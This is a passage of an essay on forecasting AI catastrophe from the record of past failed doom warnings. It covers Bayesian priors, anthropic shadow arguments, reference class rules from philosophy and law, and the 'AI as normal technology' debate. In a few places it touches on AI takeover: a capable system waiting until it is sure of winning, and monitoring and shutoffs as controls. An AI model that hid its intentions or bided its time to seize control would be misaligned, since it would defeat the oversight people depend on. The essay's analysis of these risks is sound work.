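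Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) traces such warnings back to the years after the First World War, when many politicians and writers expected the next war to destroy civilisation. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, but civilisation survived, so Landau-Taylor counts the prediction as a failure. Someone scoring warnings of mass death would count it as correct. Landau-Taylor also includes the fear that pollution would make the world uninhabitable, but he reports that wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s, so at least part of the harm in that warning was prevented.

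People worried about AI have their own lists. In *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on how to answer people who dismiss "doomsday prophets", Will Petillo considered only doomsday warnings that many relevant experts had supported, and came up with four: overpopulation, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. Petillo judged the overpopulation warning false and the other three real, and credited international effort with wholly or partly averting disaster. Petillo admitted to working from memory, and people who think a warning was right are the most likely to remember it as expert-backed.

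Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reduced this problem by using a list that someone else had compiled. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of Mazur's book of the same name, he took 31 public controversies about health and technology between 1948 and 1971 from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. With a generation of further evidence, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

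| Compiler | How a warning gets on the list | Judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberman and Kwon | The compilers think it was unfounded | None |
| Lewis, for CSIS | It is a well-known prediction of doom, other than nuclear war | None |
| Petillo, in *Memetic Judo #1* | Many experts supported it | 3 of 4 |
| Mazur | An earlier author had recorded it as a public controversy | 18 of 31 |

Mazur's figure deserves the most trust because Lawless chose the cases before the later evidence was in. But Mazur judged which warnings were valid, and those judgments can be disputed. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur for eight of their alleged false alarms and accept only one, the corn disease, as a real false alarm. Mazur's cases are also health scares, in which a valid warning means that a product harmed some people, so the 58% rate may not hold for warnings about human extinction.

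Many items on informal lists of failed doom predictions were warnings of lesser harms. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains could drive passengers insane, and after several people died, New Yorkers demanded that overhead electric wires be buried. They feared madness and electrocution, not the end of the world. A list that counts every worry about a new technology as a prophecy of doom can include hundreds of failures, but we can learn very little from them about warnings of extinction.

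### Have the warnings about AI already failed?

At the same conference, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. A common example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019. OpenAI later released the full model, and nothing terrible happened.

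But OpenAI had held the model back to study the risk of misinformation and similar misuse. It had not predicted a catastrophe. Other examples are proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, classed models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ computing operations as a potential existential risk if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers didn't intend. Models above the lower limit were already in public use, so that limit looks far too cautious in hindsight. Still, asking for safety checks at a certain level of computing isn't the same as predicting disaster at that level.

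When a writer on AI safety asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, nobody supplied one that qualified. This is weak evidence that none exist, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of the writer's followers shared the concern about AI.

The safe release of a model such as GPT-2 is evidence about models of similar ability, but the most prominent warnings concern systems that surpass human abilities. Geoffrey Hinton estimated in 2023 that such systems would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say before 2043 that his forecast has failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky refuses to give dates. That may be honest, since the timing is very uncertain, but it means nobody can show that the catastrophe he predicts is overdue. According to Palladium, the public loses interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't arrived within 20 or 30 years. Sceptics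 are entitled to ask for a date or some other sign that would show a warning had failed, and to give less credit to anyone who offers neither.

### A better list

One proposal circulated among people working on AI safety is to pay researchers up to $20,000 to compile a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe to society. The dataset would record whether the people building the technology were among those warning about it, and how well the arguments would have stood up to scrutiny at the time. The person who proposed it had asked several people in the field and found no such dataset.

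Mazur's results suggest that the source of each warning is worth recording. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing normal research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Resources points out exceptions such as Rachel Carson, who wrote her attack on the pesticide DDT as a journalist and citizen. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared in isolation, and less likely if the news was already full of other health threats. The amount of hype made no difference.

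Warnings about AI would score well on some of these questions and badly on others. They have come from Hinton and other leading researchers, but also from many campaigners, at a time when people were already anxious about pandemics and the climate. A dataset would let forecasters compare them with, for example, all the warnings from a technology's own developers. That group would include Berg's warning but exclude a Hawaiian man's lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider. The comparison would be fairer than one with railway madness, but it might leave only a few cases.

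Rigour would be the hardest thing to record, because an argument looks sloppier once everyone knows that its conclusion was false. Researchers could avoid this by giving the original texts to readers who don't know what happened next, although that would be difficult with anything as famous as Y2K. They would also need to set the rule for including cases before looking at outcomes, and to record prevented harms and untested warnings as separate categories. Without these precautions, a $20,000 dataset would have much the same faults as the free ones.

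### From a record of zero to a probability

None of the past warnings was followed by human extinction, whichever cases a compiler includes, so the simplest estimate of the rate is zero. Accepting that estimate would repeat the mistake of the traveller who relied on the Boeing 787's clean record. Statisticians avoid this mistake by combining the record with a prior.

Suppose that each technology in some class has the same unknown probability *p* of causing extinction, and that the outcomes are independent. The calculation has three steps:

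1. Describe the uncertainty about *p* before looking at the record. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), in which the weight on each value of *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*).
2. Multiply by the probability of the record. The chance that *n* technologies all turn out safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
3. The product is another beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). Its average is the probability of extinction from the next technology:

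estimate = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The prior therefore works like *a* + *b* imaginary earlier cases, *a* of which were catastrophes. Laplace used *a* = *b* = 1, which makes every value of *p* equally likely. Another standard choice, named after Harold Jeffreys, is *a* = *b* = 0.5. Both have an average of 50%. Someone who thinks a new technology is unlikely to cause extinction might use Beta(0.01, 0.99), which has an average of 1%. After ten safe technologies, the three priors give estimates of 1/12, 0.5/11 and 0.01/11, respectively.

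| Prior | Estimate with no cases | After 10 safe cases | After 100 safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Estimates from the same ten cases differ by a factor of more than 90. The last two rows both start from 1% but end up ten times apart. Beta(1, 99) represents a forecaster who is fairly sure the rate is around 1%, and ten safe cases are what that forecaster expected. Beta(0.01, 0.99) represents someone who thinks the rate is almost certainly negligible but might be large. About nine-tenths of that person's 1% comes from the possibility that the rate is above 10%, and ten safe cases are strong evidence against that possibility.

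The prior matters this much only because there are no catastrophes to count. If *k* of the *n* cases ended badly, the estimate is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). For Mazur's 18 valid warnings out of 31, the first three priors in the table all give estimates between 56% and 58%.

Laplace's prior comes from a calculation of the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After 10,000 sunrises, it gives about 99.99%. Laplace pointed out that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise should be far more confident than that. The formula is meant for people who know only the count, and everyone knows more than that about technology. It also starts from a 50% chance that any alarming invention will kill everyone, which is mathematically convenient but which hardly anyone believes.

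A forecaster who discards past cases because AI is too different from them makes this problem worse. If ten past technologies were only as informative as one good comparison, *n* would fall to 1 and Jeffreys' prior would give 25%. With no new evidence about AI, the estimate rises only because it moves back toward the prior's arbitrary starting point.

We can ask which rates the record excludes without choosing a prior. If each technology had a 37% chance of causing extinction, all ten would turn out safe only about 1% of the time (0.63^10 ≈ 0.01). Ten safe cases are strong evidence against any rate above 37% and much weaker evidence against lower ones. At 20%, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI, ten safe cases would occur about 11% of the time. At the sceptics' 0.12%, they would occur about 99% of the time, so the record favours the lower figure by about 9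 to 1.

Those odds apply only if AI is a typical member of the class. The concerned group gives AI a 20% chance of ending the world, but hardly any of them would give the same odds to feared technologies in general, so they too would expect gene-splicing to have a safe record. The formula also assumes that the risk is the same for every technology. Landau-Taylor, although a sceptic about AI doom, accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and *Memetic Judo #1* describes the same trend as a "blast radius" that expands from swords to nuclear weapons. If that's right, a safe record from weaker technologies understates the risk from stronger ones, though the formula doesn't show by how much.

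### Which inventions count as threatening?

The number of cases, *n*, also depends on judgement. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that a threatening invention would cause human extinction using Jeffreys' prior, which simplifies the formula to 1/(2 + 2*n*). He picked inventions from a historical timeline for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction, and counted them in three ways. His results for the first ten years after an invention imply the numbers of cases shown here.

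| What he counted | Cases implied | Estimated chance of extinction | Rate that would give so long a safe record only a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every threatening invention | about 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Past technologies, if they seemed threatening as often as today's emerging ones do | about 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% |

All three counts describe the same history without human extinction, yet the highest estimate is about eleven times the lowest. The first two rows differ because of how finely Freitas-Groff divided the inventions. He put an invention in the same category as an earlier one if it made the earlier one obsolete. Grouping makes sense when inventions share their dangers, because the formula treats each case as an independent test. If nine improved explosives have not caused extinction, a tenth that does not either adds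 little evidence. Without any grouping, someone could count 500 released AI models as 500 safe cases and estimate a 0.1% risk for the next one, however much more capable it was.

Freitas-Groff's list covers inventions that he himself could imagine ending the world, whether or not anyone had warned about them. It is therefore a record of dangerous technologies, and a count of actual warnings might be larger or smaller. He acknowledged that his estimates depend heavily on the prior. He thought they were too high because they start from even odds and ignore everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggested treating them as something like an upper bound.

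### Would anyone be left to count?

Some people argue that a record without extinctions is worthless as evidence, because nobody could be alive to observe a different one. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom called this an observation selection effect: all observers find that their species has survived so far, whatever the risk was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied the idea to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They argued that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would have left no observers.

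Suppose people on each of 1,000 Earth-like planets develop ten technologies, each with a 20% chance of killing everyone. People would survive on about 107 of the planets. On another 1,000 planets, each technology has only a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and people would survive on about 990. The surviving historians in both groups would have identical records of ten technologies and no extinctions, so they couldn't tell from those records which group their planet was in.

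In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim that these unobservable histories bias estimates from the historical record. The post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues for ignoring the effect, though its author was extremely uncertain. One argument for this view is that the historians know they are alive, as well as what is in their records. Of the 1,097 surviving planets, 990 are in the safer group. Historians who concluded that their technologies had been fairly safe would therefore be right about 90% of the time, which matches the 9 to 1 odds that the ordinary calculation gives for ten safe cases.

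The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Those who think they may not can reply that a large enough universe would contain survivors whatever the risk. But this has odd consequences, as an example from the philosopher John Leslie shows. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and they all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose. The critics seem to have the better argument. If they are wrong, the safe cases drop out of the formula and the forecaster is left with the prior. For someone using Beta(0.01, 0.99), this would raise the estimate from 0.09% back to 1%.

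Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that would not be biased by the fact that we survived. They used the Earth's formation date, because if cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. This method works for dangers that have existed throughout the history of the universe, but not for a technology that is a few decades old.

The effect also depends on how deadly the disaster is. Suppose that a disaster has a probability *P* of happening in some period and that humanity would survive it with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still have people in them at the end, the share that includes the disaster is

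*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and nobody could survive, the share is zero, and anyone looking back would be unable to see the danger. The share rises to 9% if the chance of survival is 10%, and to 47%, close to the true 50%, if the chance is 90%. If survival is certain, there is no distortion. A pandemic or war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to record it.

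Survivorship bias can't explain the shortage of smaller disasters, because people would have survived to remember them. No technological accident has killed even 1% of humanity. If new technologies often came close to wiping everyone out, many accidents should have killed 1% or 10%. Survivorship bias also couldn't hide a takeover that left humans alive, since they would know they had lost control.

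A lack of small accidents is less reassuring when the danger has no small versions. The strangelets people feared from colliders would have either consumed the Earth or done nothing, so there would have been no minor accidents to learn from. People who worry about AI disagree about whether it is this sort of danger. Some expect smaller takeover attempts to fail in public before a serious one, and others think a sufficiently capable system would wait until it was sure of winning.

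## Are there rules for choosing the right reference class?

The share of past warnings that came true depends heavily on who compiled the list and how. Philosophers have looked for a rule for making such choices since the nineteenth century, when the logician John Venn observed that, if we want to know a person's chance of survival, that person belongs to countless classes at once. Statisticians and legal scholars have since looked for one too.

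To compare their proposals, suppose a historian has collected 100 past warnings about technologies, of which 5 came true. Four of the 100 came from people who were building the technology they warned about, and 2 of those came true. Now the builders of a new technology warn that it will cause a disaster. The chance that they are right is 5% based on all the warnings, but 50% based on builders' warnings alone.

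### Two good arguments with different answers

The step from a class to a single case is a form of argument called a statistical syllogism, or direct inference:

1. A proportion *r* of the members of class *R* have outcome *T*.
2. Case *c* is a member of *R*.
3. Therefore the probability that *c* has outcome *T* is *r*.

Statistical syllogisms with true premises can contradict each other, unlike deductive arguments with true premises and valid steps. For example, 5% of all past warnings came true, but 50% of those from builders did, so a new warning from a builder could be assigned either probability. The reference class problem is that there is no agreed rule for deciding which argument to follow.

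The new warning isn't one of the historian's 100, so the forecaster has to treat the 100 as a sample of all warnings, past and future, and the 4 as a sample of all builders' warnings. Several of the rules below work well when the long-run rates are known but badly when the forecaster has only a small sample.

### Narrow, but not too narrow

The best-known rule comes from Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem. In 1949 he recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Here the narrower class is the builders' warnings, so the forecast depends on whether four cases are enough for reliable statistics. A forecaster who requires at least 30 cases will use the broader class and say 5%, while one who accepts four will say 50%.

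Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that narrowing a class tends to make its statistics less reliable, as it does for airline accident rates. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, add that it is hard to define what counts as a suitable statistic. Reichenbach knew that his rule didn't always give a single answer. He held that probability applies literally only to long sequences of events, and that practical needs often decide which class to use for a single event. This view is more useful to an insurer with thousands of customers than to someone facing one new technology.

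Salmon reversed the rule and told forecasters to choose the broadest homogeneous class, meaning one that no relevant feature divides further. A feature is relevant if the outcome is more or less common among members that have it than in the class as a whole. Salmon's example is John Smith's chance of living another ten years. Smith's age of 42, his job as a steeplejack and his advanced lung cancer are all relevant. His eye colour is irrelevant, so a forecaster who looked only at blue-eyed steeplejacks would discard evidence for no benefit.

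Under this rule, the forecaster should leave the class of all warnings because its rate is 5%, while the rate for builders' warnings is 50%. But the same rule could also require dividing the four builders' warnings by season. If the two that came true appeared in spring and the other two in autumn, the spring group would have a rate of 100% and the autumn group a rate of zero. There are seven ways to divide four cases into two groups, and five of them would change the rate. Salmon's definition avoids this problem because it refers to frequencies in an endless sequence of cases, where accidental differences disappear, but a forecaster with only four cases can't tell an accidental difference from a real one.

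Salmon admitted that people often don't know which features are relevant. Doctors may be sure that some feature determines which infections respond to penicillin without knowing which feature. They may then use the undivided class until they learn more. So two forecasters who know different things about a technology can both follow Salmon's rule and use different classes. Salmon also conceded that an event can belong to two equally broad homogeneous classes with different rates, in which case his rule doesn't determine which one to use.

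Part of Salmon's account is that a forecaster must be able to tell whether a case belongs to the class without knowing how it turned out. This condition is useful even with very few cases. Without it, anyone could put the new warning in a class with all the past false alarms, which is narrower than the class of all warnings and contains none that came true. Philosophers call such classes gerrymandered, and Lieberman and Kwon's list of unfounded health scares is an example.

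### Specific or precise?

Henry Kyburg tried to make the trade-off between narrowness and reliability exact by giving each class a range of plausible rates instead of a single figure. Wallmann (2017) sets out the version that Kyburg developed with Choh Man Teng in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*. Under this version, if the ranges for two classes conflict, meaning that neither contains the other, the forecaster should use the narrower class. If one range lies inside the other, they should use the tighter range, even if it comes from the broader class.

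The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 1.6% to 11.3% for all warnings and 6.8% to 93.2% for builders' warnings. Neither interval contains the other, so we use the narrower class, builders' warnings. The resulting estimate of 7% to 93% reflects the uncertainty but is almost useless for forecasting.

It is also fragile. Suppose another historian decides that one of the builders' two correct warnings was a false alarm. Now 4 of the 100 warnings came true, which gives a range of 1.1% to 9.9%, and 1 of the builders' 4 warnings came true, which gives a range of 0.6% to 80.6%. The narrower range now lies inside the wider one, so the answer switches to the broad class and the upper limit falls from 93% to 10%. Wallmann criticises the rules for this sort of instability.

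Wallmann also objects that the rules treat every value in a range as equally good. In an example he borrows, a company fills urns with red and black balls, and 51% of all its balls are red. In its Taiwan division, the proportion is somewhere between 1% and 52%. Since 51% lies inside that range, Kyburg and Teng's rules give a 51% chance of drawing red from a Taiwanese urn, which makes red the better bet. But almost all of the Taiwanese range is below 50%, so black looks like the better bet.

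### Why prefer the specific class at all?

Most writers on the subject had thought it obvious that forecasters should prefer narrower classes. Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* proved that this preference makes forecasts more accurate under certain conditions. The proof covers forecasters who know the exact rate in each class and give the same probability to any two cases they can't tell apart. It measures accuracy with a "proper" scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they really believe. Under these conditions, no forecaster can be more accurate than one who uses the rate in the most specific class.

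The historian's four cases show how this works. A common proper scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a warning that came true as 1 and any other as 0. Forecasting 50% for each builder's warning gives an average error of 0.25. Forecasting 5% gives 0.45, because the error is large on the two warnings that came true.

But the historian already knows how those four turned out. The best forecast for the next warning depends on the long-run rate for builders, which nobody knows. A forecast of 50% will do better than one of 5% only if that rate is above 27.5%. Four cases are too few to tell whether it is, since a true rate of 20% would still produce two or more successes in four about 18% of the time. In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn names only two exceptions to the preference for narrower classes: gerrymandering, and a lack of evidence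 for a precise rate in the narrower class. The second applies to the historian and to almost anyone who studies warnings of catastrophe.

For such cases, Thorn suggested estimating the narrower class's rate from the rates typical of all possible groups of that size within the broader class. Of all the possible groups of four among the 100 warnings, 81% contain no warning that came true and only about 1% contain two or more, so a high rate for builders looks very unlikely by this method.

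Wallmann thinks this is the wrong comparison, because people choose classes by features they think are causally connected with the outcome, not at random, and they are often right. Smoking rates in the United States, for example, vary strongly with age, education and poverty. Wallmann tests Thorn's method on a military company in which 25 of the 100 members are non-commissioned officers, and supposes that these officers make up either 20% or 70% of its ten-person command unit. Under the method, 20% is about 156 times as likely as 70%, although one would expect a command unit to have a higher share of non-commissioned officers than the whole company.

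Wallmann's own proposal is Bayesian. The forecaster starts with a prior for the rate in the narrower class, based on how much the rates in classes that people actually use tend to differ from the rates in the broader classes that contain them. The forecaster then updates this prior on the cases in the narrower class. The estimate stays near the broader class's rate when there are few cases, and moves towards the rate observed in the narrower class as cases accumulate.

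For the new warning, this means blending the 5% and 50% rates. A beta prior with an average of 5% and the weight of 20 imaginary cases gives (1 + 2)/(20 + 4), or 12.5%. With the weight of only 2 cases, the estimate is 35%. This is a clear improvement on Kyburg's rules, because reclassifying one warning shifts the estimate without making it jump from one class's rate to the other's. But Wallmann leaves finding the prior to further research. For warnings about technology, there is very little to base it on, and Mazur's comparison of warnings from scientists, officials and campaigners is one of the few places to start.

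### Classes that only partly overlap

All these rules assume that one class lies inside the other. Suppose the new technology is a form of biotechnology, 1 of the historian's 20 warnings about biotechnology came true, and none of the four builders worked in that field. The new warning then belongs to both the class of builders' warnings, with a rate of 50%, and the class of biotechnology warnings, with a rate of 5%. Neither class contains the other, and no past case belongs to both.

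Reichenbach thought that nobody could draw a conclusion here without collecting more data. Thorn disagrees in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* and derives a formula for combining the two rates, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

probability = *r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂))

In Thorn's example, 60% of the people in a building's south-facing apartments own cars, as do 40% of those on the third floor. The formula gives a third-floor resident with a south-facing apartment a 50% chance of owning one, which seems sensible. But it gives the new warning a 5% chance of coming true, which seems wrong. Warnings about biotechnology came true exactly as often as warnings in general, so the subject seems to make no difference, while coming from a builder seems to make a large one. The formula implies the opposite because it treats 50% as the neutral rate and doesn't account for how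 rare the outcome is overall, which makes it a poor guide to disasters.

### Bayesians have the problem too

Some people think this is a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, can take everything known about the new warning into account and state a number.

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that each of the main theories of probability faces a version of the problem. The classical theory counts equally possible cases, so its answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. The logical theory measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, so its answer depends on which evidence is included. Propensity theories define probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so someone has to specify which features belong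 to the set-up. Salmon had already noted that this is the same question as choosing a reference class.

Bayesians can avoid the reference class problem by allowing any degree of belief that is consistent with a person's other beliefs. Then 5%, 50% and 90% are all acceptable for the new warning. Hájek calls this a "no-theory" theory because it doesn't explain why anyone should act on the number. Bayesians who want a stricter rule usually say that beliefs should match known frequencies, but then they have to say which frequencies, which is the reference class problem again.

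Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Disaster has one probability given that someone has issued a warning, and another given that the technology's builders have issued it. These don't conflict, just as a person can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which conditional probability someone should act on.

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan replies that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should shape those beliefs, and that renaming the probabilities doesn't help with that. Likewise, someone who calls a 20% risk of catastrophe from AI a personal degree of belief still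 has to explain what that belief is based on.

### Two proposals from the courtroom

In a court case, each side has a reason to choose the reference class that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, since their normal risk is low. The company will point out that she smokes, which puts her in a class with a higher normal risk. A jury can reject a silly class, such as women who like sushi and drive red cars, but neither side will offer one. If the jury uses everything known about her, the class contains only her, and there are no statistics to draw on.

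Cheng's solution is to treat the choice of class as a choice between statistical models. A model with many adjustable parts can fit past data very closely by fitting the accidents in it, and it then predicts new cases badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. A very narrow class has the same fault, while a very broad one ignores information that would help. Statisticians have formulas that reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity. One of the best known is the Akaike information criterion:

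AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

*k* is the number of rates the model estimates, and *L* is the probability the model gives to what happened. Lower scores are better. The scores for the historian's list are as follows:

| How the model divides the 100 warnings | Rates to estimate | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| All in one class | 1 | 41.7 |
| Builders' warnings and all others | 2 | 36.2 |
| Each warning in a class of its own | 100 | 200 |

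The criterion decisively rejects the class of one, even though that model fits the past perfectly. It also supports separating the builders. But if the second historian reclassifies one of their warnings as a false alarm, the scores for the first two rows become 35.6 and 35.2, nearly a tie. BIC, a similar criterion that penalises complexity more heavily, then favours the single class.

A court only has to decide which of two proposed classes is better, and it can use the criteria to do that. Cheng doesn't claim to have found a way to identify the best class, which may be impossible.

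In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, the mathematician James Franklin (2010) suggests a simpler way to choose a reference class, which is to use only features relevant to the quantity being estimated. His example is Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught bringing heroin through Kennedy Airport in New York. To sentence him, a court had to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, and it used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody would use toll collectors as the reference class, because collecting tolls has nothing to do with how much heroin a smuggler carries.

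Franklin counts a feature as relevant if it correlates with the outcome and isn't redundant given the other features. The ideal class contains the cases that share all the relevant features of the case in question. People can identify relevant features by measuring correlations or by relying on what they already know about causes.

Among the historian's warnings, the correlation between coming from a builder and coming true is 0.42, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Franklin's ideal class is therefore the builders' warnings, but he adds that an ideal class is usable only if it is large enough. There are only four builders' warnings, so the standard error of their 50% rate is 25 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points would take about 100 such warnings. When the ideal class is too small, Franklin uses the broader classes instead, but he says that how to combine them when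 they disagree is an unsolved problem.

Franklin also doubts that simplicity itself makes a model predict well, and describes another check called cross-validation. The forecaster leaves out one case, predicts it from the rest, and repeats this for every case. Predicting each builder's warning from the other three gives an average squared error of 0.44, compared with 0.46 when predicting it from the other 99 warnings on the list. The narrow class therefore loses almost all of the large advantage it had when it was scored on its own cases.

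### What a few disputed cases cannot supply

Cheng's and Franklin's methods suit house prices and drug seizures, where there are many cases and nobody disputes the outcomes. Warnings of catastrophe are few, and their outcomes are open to dispute. Recombinant DNA and Y2K each combined a false alarm with a real hazard, so a historian who had to pick one label for each could defend either. That choice can decide the result when a reference class has only four cases, though it would hardly matter among thousands.

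Small lists also run out of cases quickly when they are divided by feature. Seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the warning came from a builder and whether it concerned a weapon, create 128 possible classes, which is more than the number of warnings on the historian's list.

The methods also assume that nobody chose the features after seeing the outcomes. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that criteria such as AIC can't correct for overfitting if people design their models around the data or try too many models. If it made no difference whether a warning came from a builder, at least two of the builders' four warnings would be among the five true ones only about 1.2% of the time. That result is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks if the forecaster tried many features. A forecaster who tried 60 unrelated features, each shared by four warnings,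 would have about an even chance of finding at least one that looked as good. Everyone who argues about AI already knows how the famous warnings turned out, and can keep trying features until one gives the answer they want.

Another obstacle is that model selection can only compare models of the same data, so a forecaster cannot use its scores to decide whether to start from past warnings or from what happened to other species when humans arrived.

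Recent work in machine learning offers only limited help. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating a single probability from making many predictions at once. Statistical methods can greatly reduce disagreement over a large number of predictions, but they can't settle an individual case, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

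### A test of relevance

Relevance can still guide the choice of class when there are few cases. Salmon prohibits dividing a class by irrelevant features, Franklin allows people to judge relevance from their knowledge of causes as well as from data, and Wallmann explains that narrower classes are informative because people choose them for causal reasons. Together, these ideas suggest excluding a case because of a feature only if there is evidence or a causal argument that the feature changes the outcome.

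Evidence here means that cases with and without a feature differ in outcome by too much for chance to be a likely explanation, and that someone had a reason to examine that feature beforehand. A causal argument explains how the feature would make the outcome more or less likely, preferably through a mechanism that people have observed elsewhere. Causal arguments are easier to find than evidence, so they need more suspicion. Franklin wants experts or opposing lawyers to question them, and mentions that people tend to give too much weight to very rare disasters.

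Anyone who wants to exclude a case from a reference class bears the burden of proof. Forecasters tend to think their own problem is unique, so a rule that excluded every case that seemed different would exclude nearly all of them. Being unprecedented is not enough either, because every technology on the historian's list was once unprecedented.

The fact that a warning comes from a builder of the technology probably passes the test. The historian's figures provide some evidence that it matters, and there is a plausible mechanism, since builders know their technology well and may lose money or a career by warning about it. But builders may also benefit from a frightening warning, because it can make their product sound powerful. Publication in spring fails the test, even though it divides the four cases neatly, unless someone can explain why the season would matter.

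The same test applies to people who want to move a warning into a less reliable class. A sceptic who dismisses the case for AI risk as a long, abstract argument has to show that such arguments about technology fail more often than short ones. Someone who says that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could pursue its own goals has to explain how that would make a catastrophe more likely.

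Passing the test shows only that the class's rate needs adjusting, and a forecaster still has to say in which direction and by how much. The historian's four cases are compatible with a builder's warning having twice the odds of being right, which would raise the 5% to about 10%, or ten times the odds, which would raise it to about 34%.

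## Which features of AI set it apart from earlier feared technologies?

AI differs from gene-splicing, particle colliders, nanoreplicators and the Y2K bug in dozens of ways, most of them irrelevant to forecasting. A difference justifies setting an earlier case aside only if evidence or a plausible mechanism shows that the difference changes the chance of harm. The table lists the differences that matter most in the debate. It describes the earlier cases as they were when people debated them, and AI as of December 2026.

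| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Colliders | Nanoreplicators | Y2K | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the technology exist? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but not the superhuman systems people fear most |
| Could nature or experiments limit the risk? | Partly | Yes, with help from theory | Hardly | Yes | Only for current models |
| Was there a deadline and a known repair? | No | No | No | Both | No |
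| Could the hazard pursue goals? | No | No | No | No | Yes, to some extent |
| Did the builders give the warning? | Yes | No, they answered it | Its main advocate did | Yes | Yes |
| What risk did insiders state? | "Little or no risk" | At most 1 in 50 million | No figure | 5% for serious disruption in Britain | Often 5% or more for extinction or something as bad |
| Did smaller incidents come first? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
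| Did the developers stop? | Yes, for some months | No | Nothing to stop | Does not apply | They have delayed some work |

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest argument for treating AI like other inventions in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, because both changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them.

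Much of their argument is about how quickly a technology comes into use. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products and organisations have to learn to use them. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

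Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A system can be extremely good at a task and still control nothing important unless people give it that control. People have little reason to do so until the system has proved reliable at less important work, where one that badly misread its instructions would fail first. They can also restrict its access, monitor it, audit it and install automatic shutoffs, as they do with other software they don't fully trust. None of this requires first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people with good tools at forecasting or persuasion, two skills that would be very useful in a takeover.

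If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, the safe record of earlier technologies deserves considerable weight in forecasts about AI, because the slow adoption and gradual correction that made those technologies safe would work on AI too. But in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), proponents of this view and forecasters who expect much faster change agreed that AI able to outdo people at essentially everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The two groups disagree mainly about whether such AI will arrive soon.

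### The case for an exception

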